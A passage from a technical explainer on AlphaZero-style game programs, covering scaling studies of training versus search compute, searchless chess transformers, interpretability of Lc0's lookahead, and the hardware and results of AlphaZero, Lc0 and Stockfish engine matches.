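Braun first tried to convert an ordinary network after training. The numbers inside it grew from about 0.8 near the input to more than 40 in later layers. 256 values spread over the range from 0 to 40 are about 0.16 apart, so a number such as 0.05 becomes zero. The converted network chose the same top move as the original in only 13–26% of positions, depending on the settings. Search guided by such a network would have been fast but would have used the wrong priors.

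Braun then redesigned the network to keep its internal numbers between 0 and 6, so the 256 available values were only about 0.02 apart. Training also simulated the rounding, so the network could learn weights that worked despite it. The most sensitive parts, including the policy and value heads, kept higher precision.

Most of the measured speed-up came before the move to 8 bits. Evaluation at 16 bits was 1.86 times as fast in TensorRT as in other software, so the better software probably accounts for most of that gain. Using 8 bits added 14% for Braun's smaller network and 39% for the larger one. Braun did not measure how much the redesign and rounding might have reduced playing strength.

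## Scaling studies: trading training compute for thinking time

An AlphaZero-style program can use computation for training or for the search before each move of a match. A better-trained network needs less search to reach a given strength. Researchers have measured this tradeoff by training many small programs with different compute budgets.

### Hex on seven board sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying network size and training length. Jones saved 2,800 versions during training and rated them in matches against each other, with perfect play set at 0 Elo. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours, and the best models played as well as a perfect player.

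For each amount of training compute, Jones picked the strongest version. Strength stayed near random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute until it reached perfect play. The same slope fitted all seven board sizes. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board took about 2,400 times as much as a 5 × 5 board. Curves fitted to the small boards also predicted the results on larger ones.

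These programs learned without some of the usual protections against cycling. They never played against old versions of themselves, and they kept only the latest 2 million positions, about 64 moves from each of 32,000 simultaneous games. Stable learning therefore does not always require a long history of past games, at least on small boards.

### What extra training is worth

Jones used 64-simulation searches in training and in the main matches, then rated some of the 9 × 9 versions again with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. To reach a given strength, a version trained with ten times the compute needed about one-fifteenth of the thinking compute, down to a minimum search of one position.

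Suppose a program trained with 10^15 operations needs 300 network evaluations per move to reach a certain rating. At 500,000 operations per evaluation, which is typical of a small network that can master the 9 × 9 board, each move takes 150 million operations. With 10^16 operations of training, a network of the same size could reach that rating with 20 evaluations, or 10 million operations. The extra training takes 9 × 10^15 operations and saves 140 million per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 64 million moves.

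Another tenfold increase in training would leave only one or two evaluations per move. This step uses ten times as much compute as the previous one and saves a fifteenth as much per move, so the program must play 150 times as many moves, nearly 10 billion, before the savings equal the added training compute. Further training would have no search left to replace. Long training therefore suits a program that will play a huge number of games or has to move quickly, while longer thinking uses less total compute for a single match.

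Most of the extra training compute also goes to search, so in effect, search done once in training replaces search repeated in every match. The exchange rate between training compute and thinking time comes from one game on one board size, with small networks and a modified search that works well with few simulations, so it may not hold for chess or full-size Go.

### How large the network should be

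Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. They trained each network six times, always with 300 simulations per move. With ample training, increasing the number of weights tenfold added about 350 Elo in both games.

When each compute budget was spent on a network of the best size, ten times the compute added about 220 Elo, less than half of Jones's figure. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but suggest that the choice of games or the shape of the networks may explain the difference. The best way to use ten times the compute was to make the network about four times as large and train it for about 2.4 times as many steps. Larger networks were more sample-efficient.

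By this rule, AlphaZero's networks may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small networks and simple games it is based on, and a larger network also slows down play. Neumann and Gros tested the effect of this slowdown in Connect Four by giving every player the same thinking compute, so larger networks ran fewer simulations. Strength rose with network size at first, but the trend did not hold for the largest networks.

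Jones used 64 simulations in every training run, and Neumann and Gros used 300, so we can't tell from their curves whether search in the training loop caused the gains. A method without search might improve just as steadily with compute. Testing this would require runs without search on the same compute budgets. The closest comparison is by Ota and colleagues, who found that in Go, a method without search learned faster than AlphaZero on small budgets.

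### Common positions, and games where scaling reverses

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) tries to explain these regular gains by how often positions occur. In Connect Four and Pentago, the *n*th most common position in self-play appears with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*α*, with *α* between 0.8 and 1. This means that a few positions appear very often, while a vast number appear only once or twice. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

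In Connect Four, the networks valued common positions most accurately, and larger networks were more accurate overall. If a larger network can learn more positions, starting with the most common, each increase in size brings a smaller but predictable gain. The common positions come mostly from the start of the game, so the networks were most accurate on the positions that a conventional solver takes longest to evaluate.

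Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, do not follow this pattern. In both, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Because players keep removing pieces, many games end in the same nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in training. Large Oware networks predicted the results of these late positions better than small networks did, but were worse on early ones. The largest network first learned the early positions and then partly forgot them. Its better late predictions did not make up for this, because even a simple search can handle an almost finished game.

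Neumann and Gros suggest that the results of late positions stay fixed during training, while those of early positions change as the program improves, so the network forgets the early ones more easily. This explanation is incomplete, since removing late positions from the training data does not solve the problem. Whatever the cause, search in the training loop did not prevent the forgetting.

### Longer thinking in chess

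Braun rated one trained chess network with increasing amounts of search.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating comes from 100 games against Stockfish 13 with a fixed search limit and has a margin of error of about 50 points. The last two gains are too close to tell apart, but the gains clearly decline overall. With search, Braun also played a weaker Stockfish setting at each level, and those ratings give gains of 495, 245 and 179 points per tenfold increase. The two longest searches ran several simulations at once, which may have lowered their ratings by a few points.

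Jones's results imply a similar gain for short searches. If 15 times the thinking adds the same 500 Elo as ten times the training, then ten times the thinking adds about 425. Jones's search trees held at most 512 positions, below the range where Braun's gains fell sharply.

Longer thinking was a poor substitute for a better network. Braun used stored games and search results to train a network with about a thirteenth as many weights as the full network. With 100,000 simulations, the smaller network reached 2,873 Elo, about the same as the full network with 1,000 simulations. In an earlier test, another small network trailed its teacher by 176 Elo when both used 25 simulations and by 258 when both used 250, so the stronger network gained more from the extra search.

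The full network was trained on searches of up to 600 simulations but learned only part of what they found. Interpolating between the table's rows gives a rating of about 2,800 for a player that searches that much, over 1,100 points above the network alone. The gap was even larger for AlphaGo Zero, whose rating fell by 2,130 points when its network played without search.

### Chess networks that play without search

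In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search a much larger network can learn. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds analysing each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken one processor about 24 years.

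The team then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million weights, evaluates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The team compared it with AlphaZero and Lc0 in a tournament.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 |
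| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Lc0, policy only | 2,292 |
| Lc0, value only | 2,418 |
| Lc0, 400 simulations | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 |

The transformer played far better than AlphaZero's network without search, but it was still 412 Elo below the Stockfish searches it had learned from. Stockfish never used the transformer, so Stockfish's labels, unlike AlphaZero's training targets, could not improve as the network did.

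Lc0's policy was about as strong as the transformer but used one evaluation per position instead of one per legal move. Lc0 learned from self-play games with search, but its network also has a different design, so the training method may not explain this result. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that adapts the network to the geometry of the chessboard and made the full Lc0 engine more than 100 Elo stronger.

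Ratings for play without search depend heavily on the opponents. The largest transformer reached 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, Stockfish could help by choosing between them. A larger network was not always stronger. In a later test against Stockfish, *CHSM8* (2026) rates the largest transformer at 2,505 and a version half its size at 2,584.

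### Lookahead inside the network

A network that plays well in a single evaluation might rely on patterns or might have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Lc0's policy network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not.

The network keeps separate internal numbers for each square. The team replaced the numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move. The square the player would move to next, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its numbers in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. A simple program could also predict that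 later move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

These puzzles favor positions where lookahead is useful, so the network may not look ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looks depends strongly on the position.

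The network can also find a solution and then fail to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified the move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move, often a sacrifice, but the final output was usually a quieter move. When they shifted the network's internal numbers away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

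Search would have corrected most of these mistakes. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move above the one after the mistaken move, so looking one move ahead would have been enough to choose correctly. Sandmann and colleagues also found that the search policy for such positions would put almost all its weight on the solution. The training target was good, but the network had not learned to reproduce it in these unusual positions.

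### Improving a search-trained network without search

Training a network to imitate a search may not be the best way to teach it to play without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that it can be worth visiting a move many times in a search even if it isn't the best choice for a player who cannot search. A network playing without search also reaches different positions from those in its training games. They therefore trained Lc0's network further through self-play without search, for about 2,000 steps.

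Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Training on puzzles alone improved puzzle-solving more but lowered playing strength by about 260 Elo, so better tactics do not necessarily make a stronger player.

The self-play was stable only with a penalty; without one, the program ended up playing a single line over and over. The version that worked best penalised the network for dropping moves to which the original Lc0 policy gave high probability. This penalty is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that appears in Grill and colleagues' account of AlphaZero's visit counts. The program no longer searched, but the Lc0 policy that kept its play varied had been learned from earlier searches.

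## Engine matches: AlphaZero's hardware against conventional chess engines

AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games but only four to play its matches. Stockfish, its opponent in chess, ran on ordinary processors. After AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, many chess programmers objected to the match conditions. AlphaZero beat Stockfish again in 2018.

### The 2017 match and the objections to it

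The first match had 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo. In twelve further 100-game matches, each starting from a popular human opening, it won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24, a lead of about 78 Elo.

Silver and colleagues gave Stockfish 64 threads but only 1 GB for its hash table. The table stores results for positions Stockfish has already searched, so it can reuse them when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Stockfish packs three entries into 32 bytes, so 1 GB holds about 100 million entries. Searching 70 million positions per second, Stockfish could fill the table in under two seconds and would then have to overwrite results it might still need.

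The fixed minute per move also handicapped Stockfish, because its developers had tuned it to manage its own clock and spend longer on difficult moves. The team used Stockfish 8, which was a year old, and published only ten of the 100 games.

The last objection was about hardware. Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* calls the result a tremendous achievement "despite a possible hardware advantage". It also lists dozens of forum discussions from the following weeks, including one titled "SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought".

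### What the 2018 match changed

For the final paper, Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,000 games against Stockfish 8 under conditions taken from the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which Stockfish 8 had won. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with a 32 GB hash table and could look up perfect play in endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero had four TPUs and 44 cores. It managed its time crudely, spending a twentieth of what remained on each move.

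In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Because of the draws, its score was only 57.5%, a lead of about 52 Elo, or about half its lead in the 2017 match. Better conditions for Stockfish may explain part of the drop, but more thinking time also tends to produce more draws, which reduce Elo differences.

Further matches addressed other objections:

- **A newer Stockfish.** AlphaZero beat the development version of 13 January 2018 by a large margin.
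- **An opening book.** It also beat a version of Stockfish that played its first moves from a strong book. The book always gave the same replies, so AlphaZero chose some of its opening moves at random to avoid repeating games, which cost it some losses.
- **Different openings.** It won from common human openings and from those used in the 2016 championship. Many of the championship openings favor one side, so both programs lost more games.
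- **Less time.** AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo with equal time, and 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

These matches addressed the complaints about memory, time control and version, but they could not settle the hardware question because the two programs still ran on different kinds of chip. DeepMind also never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could repeat the matches.

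### The cost of one position

AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million, but it spent far more computation on each one.

One evaluation by AlphaZero's network takes about 2.9 billion operations, while Stockfish uses an estimated 1,600 processor cycles per position. The Stockfish estimate is based on the hardware listed by Chess Programming Wiki, two 22-core chips with a base speed of 2.2 billion cycles per second. All 44 cores together run about 97 billion cycles per second, and Stockfish searches 60 million positions in that time. If the chips ran above their base speed, as they often can, the figure could be nearer 2,000 cycles.

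| Estimate | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Work per position | 2.9 billion operations | 1,600 cycles |
| Work per second | 174 trillion operations | 97 billion cycles |

A core can complete several instructions in one cycle, so a count of cycles can understate the number of operations. Even if Stockfish averaged four instructions per cycle, AlphaZero did about 450 times as much arithmetic per second. With a tenth of Stockfish's time, it did about 45 times as much arithmetic per move while examining a ten-thousandth as many positions.

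Silver and colleagues argue that the network lets AlphaZero concentrate on the most promising lines. The match results support this, but they show only that AlphaZero needed to search fewer positions, not that it needed less computation.

### Peak operations, power and price

The size of the hardware gap between AlphaZero and Stockfish depends on the measure. Google rates the first-generation TPU at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second and at most 75 watts. Two 22-core Xeons of the kind Stockfish used can reach about 3.1 trillion floating-point operations per second at base speed. Intel rates each Xeon at 145 watts and listed it at $4,115.

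Google never sold the TPU, so the price estimate uses the Titan V, a $2,999 graphics card of similar speed. The estimates below also assume that AlphaZero's 44 cores were the same as Stockfish's.

| Estimate | AlphaZero's machine | Stockfish's machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 371 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 120 |
| Maximum power | 590 watts | 290 watts | 2.0 |
| Price of main chips | $20,200 | $8,200 | 2.5 |

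Giving AlphaZero a tenth of the time was roughly like running it on a machine a tenth as fast. With that adjustment, Stockfish had about five times as much energy and four times as much hardware by price, and AlphaZero still won. AlphaZero kept a twelvefold advantage in peak operations, though.

Peak operations are a poor guide to what Stockfish could have done with better hardware. A TPU is built to multiply large matrices, while Stockfish's search consists mostly of short calculations, branches and memory lookups. Silver and colleagues point out that Stockfish cannot use GPUs or TPUs. AlphaZero could run on ordinary processors, but very slowly. No single machine would suit both programs, so a match on identical hardware would also favor one of them.

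### A network for ordinary processors

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type of network that shogi programmers had invented. It evaluated most positions in place of the handcrafted formula, but Stockfish still used alpha-beta search.

Each input to the first Stockfish network combines the square of one king with the type, color and square of a piece other than a king. Each side's king has about 41,000 of these inputs, but at most 30 are active at once, because a position has at most 30 such pieces. The first layer has 256 weights for each input, and it sums the weights of the active inputs to produce 256 numbers for each king. The resulting 512 numbers pass through two layers of 32 numbers to a single output, the evaluation.

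The first layer contains about 10.5 million weights, almost half as many as the residual blocks of AlphaZero's network, but it takes little computation because the program rarely recalculates it from scratch. When a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the weights for a knight on f3 and adds those for a knight on e5. Doing this for both kings' halves of the layer takes 1,024 additions or subtractions, compared with 15,360 to add up the weights for all 30 pieces. A capture changes three inputs instead of two. After a king move, the program must recalculate that king's half of the layer.

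The remaining layers take about 17,400 multiplications and as many additions. One evaluation therefore takes about 36,000 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the number AlphaZero's network takes. Processors can also multiply 32 of these small whole numbers with one instruction.

This shortcut suits alpha-beta search, which usually gets from one position to the next by making or undoing a single move. It would not work in AlphaZero's network, where dozens of convolutions spread the effect of each move across the whole board.

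Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, won about ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. (In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colors.) Both versions ran alpha-beta search on ordinary processors, so most of this gain probably came from Stockfish 12's neural network for evaluating positions. This suggests that much of AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish 8 could also have come from better evaluation rather than its search method.

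The result also weakens the 2017 paper's suggestion that neural networks need a search that averages out their errors. Silver and colleagues noted there that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with those using faster, handcrafted formulas. NNUE showed that a fast enough network can work very well with alpha-beta search. Stockfish also plays out pending captures before it evaluates a position, which removes many of the positions the network would find hardest to evaluate. Averaging may still help AlphaZero's search, but a program with a neural network can play strongly without it.

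### How Stockfish's network learns

Training an NNUE network requires a large set of positions, each with a target value. For the first networks, Stockfish computed these values with short searches. The target can also include the result of the game. For example, if the search gives a player an expected score of 60%, the player loses, and the search result has a weight of three-quarters, the target is 45%.

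Stockfish's evaluation therefore also learns from search, much as Samuel's checkers program and TreeStrap did. But AlphaZero's training loop runs continuously without human intervention, while Stockfish's developers decide when to produce new data. They then train several networks and keep the ones that win test matches.

Stockfish's developers later began training its networks on positions from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), and they credit that project's data for the networks. Lc0 produced the data through AlphaZero-style self-play on volunteers' GPUs. Stockfish uses no GPU during a match, but some of its training data took a great deal of GPU computation to produce. A comparison of match hardware leaves out that computation, and neither project appears to have published a total for it.

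Testing Stockfish also takes a lot of computing. Since 2013, volunteers have run test games to decide which changes to the engine to keep. By November 2026, these tests had used more than 20,900 years of processor time and 10.3 billion games, over 230 times as many games as AlphaZero played in its chess training. Most of the games were very fast, and many tested changes to the search rather than the network. A fair comparison would also have to count AlphaZero's development work.

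### Leela Chess Zero against Stockfish

Because DeepMind kept AlphaZero private, Lc0 became the main public test of its approach. According to "Leela Chess Zero," Lc0 lost 25 of its 28 games in its first TCEC season, in 2018, when it played in the lowest division on the processors meant for conventional engines. The next season, with two GPUs and a newer network, it won that division with 22 points out of 28. Both the hardware and the network had changed, so the results do not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

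TCEC's two best engines meet in a 100-game final called the Superfinal, where Lc0 has played Stockfish 13 times. The results for the two seasons Lc0 won come from Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. The other results come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, published by the organizer.

| Season | Ended | Lc0's wins | Draws | Lc0's losses | Lc0's score |
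|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | 9 | 81 | 10 | 49.5 |
| 15 | May 2019 | 14 | 79 | 7 | 53.5 |
| 17 | April 2020 | 17 | 71 | 12 | 52.5 |
| 18 | July 2020 | 16 | 61 | 23 | 46.5 |
| 19 | October 2020 | 9 | 73 | 18 | 45.5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | 8 | 78 | 14 | 47 |
| 21 | August 2021 | 7 | 74 | 19 | 44 |
| 23 | November 2022 | 10 | 63 | 27 | 41.5 |
| 24 | April 2023 | 16 | 64 | 20 | 48 |
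| 25 | October 2023 | 23 | 50 | 27 | 48 |
| 26 | June 2024 | 17 | 52 | 31 | 43 |
| 27 | January 2025 | 18 | 47 | 35 | 41.5 |
| 28 | September 2025 | 21 | 43 | 36 | 42.5 |

Stockfish first used NNUE in a Superfinal in season 19. In the four earlier finals, Lc0 scored 202 points out of 400, almost even. In the nine since, it has scored 401 out of 900, which puts it about 38 Elo behind. Stockfish had already won season 18 without NNUE, so NNUE may not be the only reason for the change.

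A single final is weak evidence. The Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) project gives margins of error of 33 to 49 Elo for these matches, which is more than the gap between the engines in some seasons. Lc0 led by only 18 Elo in season 17 and trailed by 14 in seasons 24 and 25. Nine defeats in a row are much harder to attribute to chance.

The choice of openings also affects the scores. Strong engines draw nearly every game from a balanced position, so the organizers pick openings that give one side an advantage. The share of draws fell from 81% in season 14 to 43% in season 28. More decisive games make a difference in strength easier to see, so Lc0's lower scores don't necessarily mean that it has fallen further behind. Unbalanced openings also reward skill at winning from a better position. In season 19, the score was level after 51 games, and Lc0 fell behind as the openings became more unbalanced.

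Technical faults can also lose an engine points. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes a game that Lc0 lost on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. Even without that loss, Stockfish would have won the match 57–43.

### How the tournament hardware changed

TCEC gives neural-network engines GPUs and conventional engines a large number of processor cores. Both sides' hardware has changed several times.

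| Season | Lc0's GPUs | Cores for conventional engines |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 88 |
| 20 | 4 V100 | 88 |
| 26 | 2 A100 | 52 |
| 28 | 8 RTX 5090 | 256 |

*The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* gives the figures for season 20. From season 23, both kinds of engine ran on the same machine, according to a post by John Kominek in the forum thread *What hardware is used for chess engine games?* They moved back to separate machines in season 28.

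Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) describes that last upgrade. On a standard benchmark, the new processors scored four and a half to five times as high as the old ones. The new GPUs had 6.3 times as many tensor cores, the units that do most of a neural network's arithmetic. Core counts are a crude measure because core speed may differ between generations of chips. Still, Lc0 probably gained at least as much hardware as Stockfish did, and its score rose only from 41.5 to 42.5. At this level, both engines seem to gain so little from extra speed that a moderate change in the hardware balance hardly affects the result.

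The hardware comparison again depends on whether it uses power or price. Chessdom puts the eight GPUs at about 3,600 watts, while Nvidia's rating of 575 watts per card gives 4,600. AMD rates the two processors at 360 watts each, or 720 in total, so Lc0 had five to six times as much power available. At launch prices, however, its eight GPUs cost about $16,000 and the processors about $23,800.

Engines can also be compared by how much hardware they need to play well. Uski, in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, prices the eight GPUs at about €20,000 and says that Stockfish would perform as well on a €500 processor, but gives no match results to support this. Stockfish plausibly needs far fewer than 256 cores to play at close to full strength, but nobody appears to have measured how little hardware it needs to equal Lc0 on eight GPUs.

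### Season 29 and the Chess.com championship

In TCEC season 29, which ended in April 2026, Lc0 failed to reach the Superfinal. Reckless, a newer conventional engine, took its place and lost to Stockfish 59–41. The win gave Stockfish its 19th TCEC title and 12th in a row. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* presents the season as the end of a long rivalry.

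Lc0 may have been at least as strong as Reckless against Stockfish, even though Reckless reached the final. Lc0 finished third in the qualifying league, according to a post in *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026), and Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, reports that it scored 50% against Stockfish in that league. That score comes from only eight games, since the league's 224 games were split among all pairings of eight engines. In the final, Reckless scored 41 points, slightly fewer than Lc0 had scored in any of its own finals. But reaching the final also depends on beating the other engines in the league, and more of them are now strong. After season 28, Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* predicted that at least six engines would compete for a place in the next final.

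Lc0 has done better in some shorter TCEC events. It won the 2023 Cup and entered the 2025 Swiss tournament as defending champion. Before that tournament, Chessdom rated Stockfish at 3,728 and Lc0 at 3,693, a 35-point gap that is close to the average in their finals since 2020.

When the Chess.com Computer Chess Championship began in 2018, Lc0 ran on four V100 GPUs and the other engines used 46 threads on two Xeon processors, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Chess.com Computer Chess Championship starts today*. Lc0 eliminated Stockfish from one championship in early 2020 and finished ahead of it in the next. Since late 2020, Stockfish has won every main event.

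Uski reports that in the semifinals around January 2026, Lc0 was last of six engines after 52 games, with 23 points to Stockfish's 30. The other four were conventional engines. Chess.com had earlier used a faulty build of Lc0 and decided to replay an event, but these standings came after the correction.

As of late 2026, the latest official releases were Stockfish 19 (September 2026) and Lc0 0.32.1 (November 2025). Tournaments often use newer development versions of both.

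### Lc0 is no longer a copy of AlphaZero

Lc0's results are also an imperfect guide to how AlphaZero would do today. In season 26 it used a transformer rather than a convolutional network like AlphaZero's. Its search had also changed. It can share results between different move orders that lead to the same position, and it can give uncertain evaluations less weight.

Lc0 also explores more widely than AlphaZero. Its settings for that season use the same formula for the exploration constant, but with larger numbers. After a million visits, the constant is about 15, compared with AlphaZero's 5.2. A separate setting flattens the network's priors, and would change 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. Long time controls give the search enough simulations to check moves with low priors.

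The table of finals is hard to use as a measure of the original method's progress because both engines changed their networks and search between seasons, and they met on different hardware with different openings.

### What the matches can separate

The matches differ in how many things they change at once.

| Match | Search method | Evaluation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 | Different | Different | Different |
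| Lc0 and current Stockfish | Different | Different | Different |
| Lc0 and conventional engines, 2022 | Different | Different | Same |
| Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 11 | Nearly the same | Different | Same |

At the 2022 World Chess Software Championship, every engine ran on the same laptop processor. Leela Chess Zero reports that Lc0 scored 6.5 points out of 10 and finished third, half a point behind the leaders. Lc0 also shared first place in the speed event. It can therefore compete with some strong conventional engines without a GPU, although ten games are too few to measure differences in strength accurately.

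The Stockfish comparison is the most informative about evaluation because its two versions searched in nearly the same way. No match isolates the search method as well, because MCTS and alpha-beta search would have to use the same network, and any choice of network would favor one of them. Stockfish's alpha-beta search relies on examining millions of positions, so AlphaZero's network would make it extremely slow. An NNUE network would be fast enough for both, but it does not produce the policy that MCTS needs to select moves.

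Stockfish's victories over Lc0 show that the strongest chess at play time does not require MCTS. However, Stockfish's network learned from searches, including millions of games in which Lc0 used MCTS to choose its moves, so these victories are not evidence that training can do without search.
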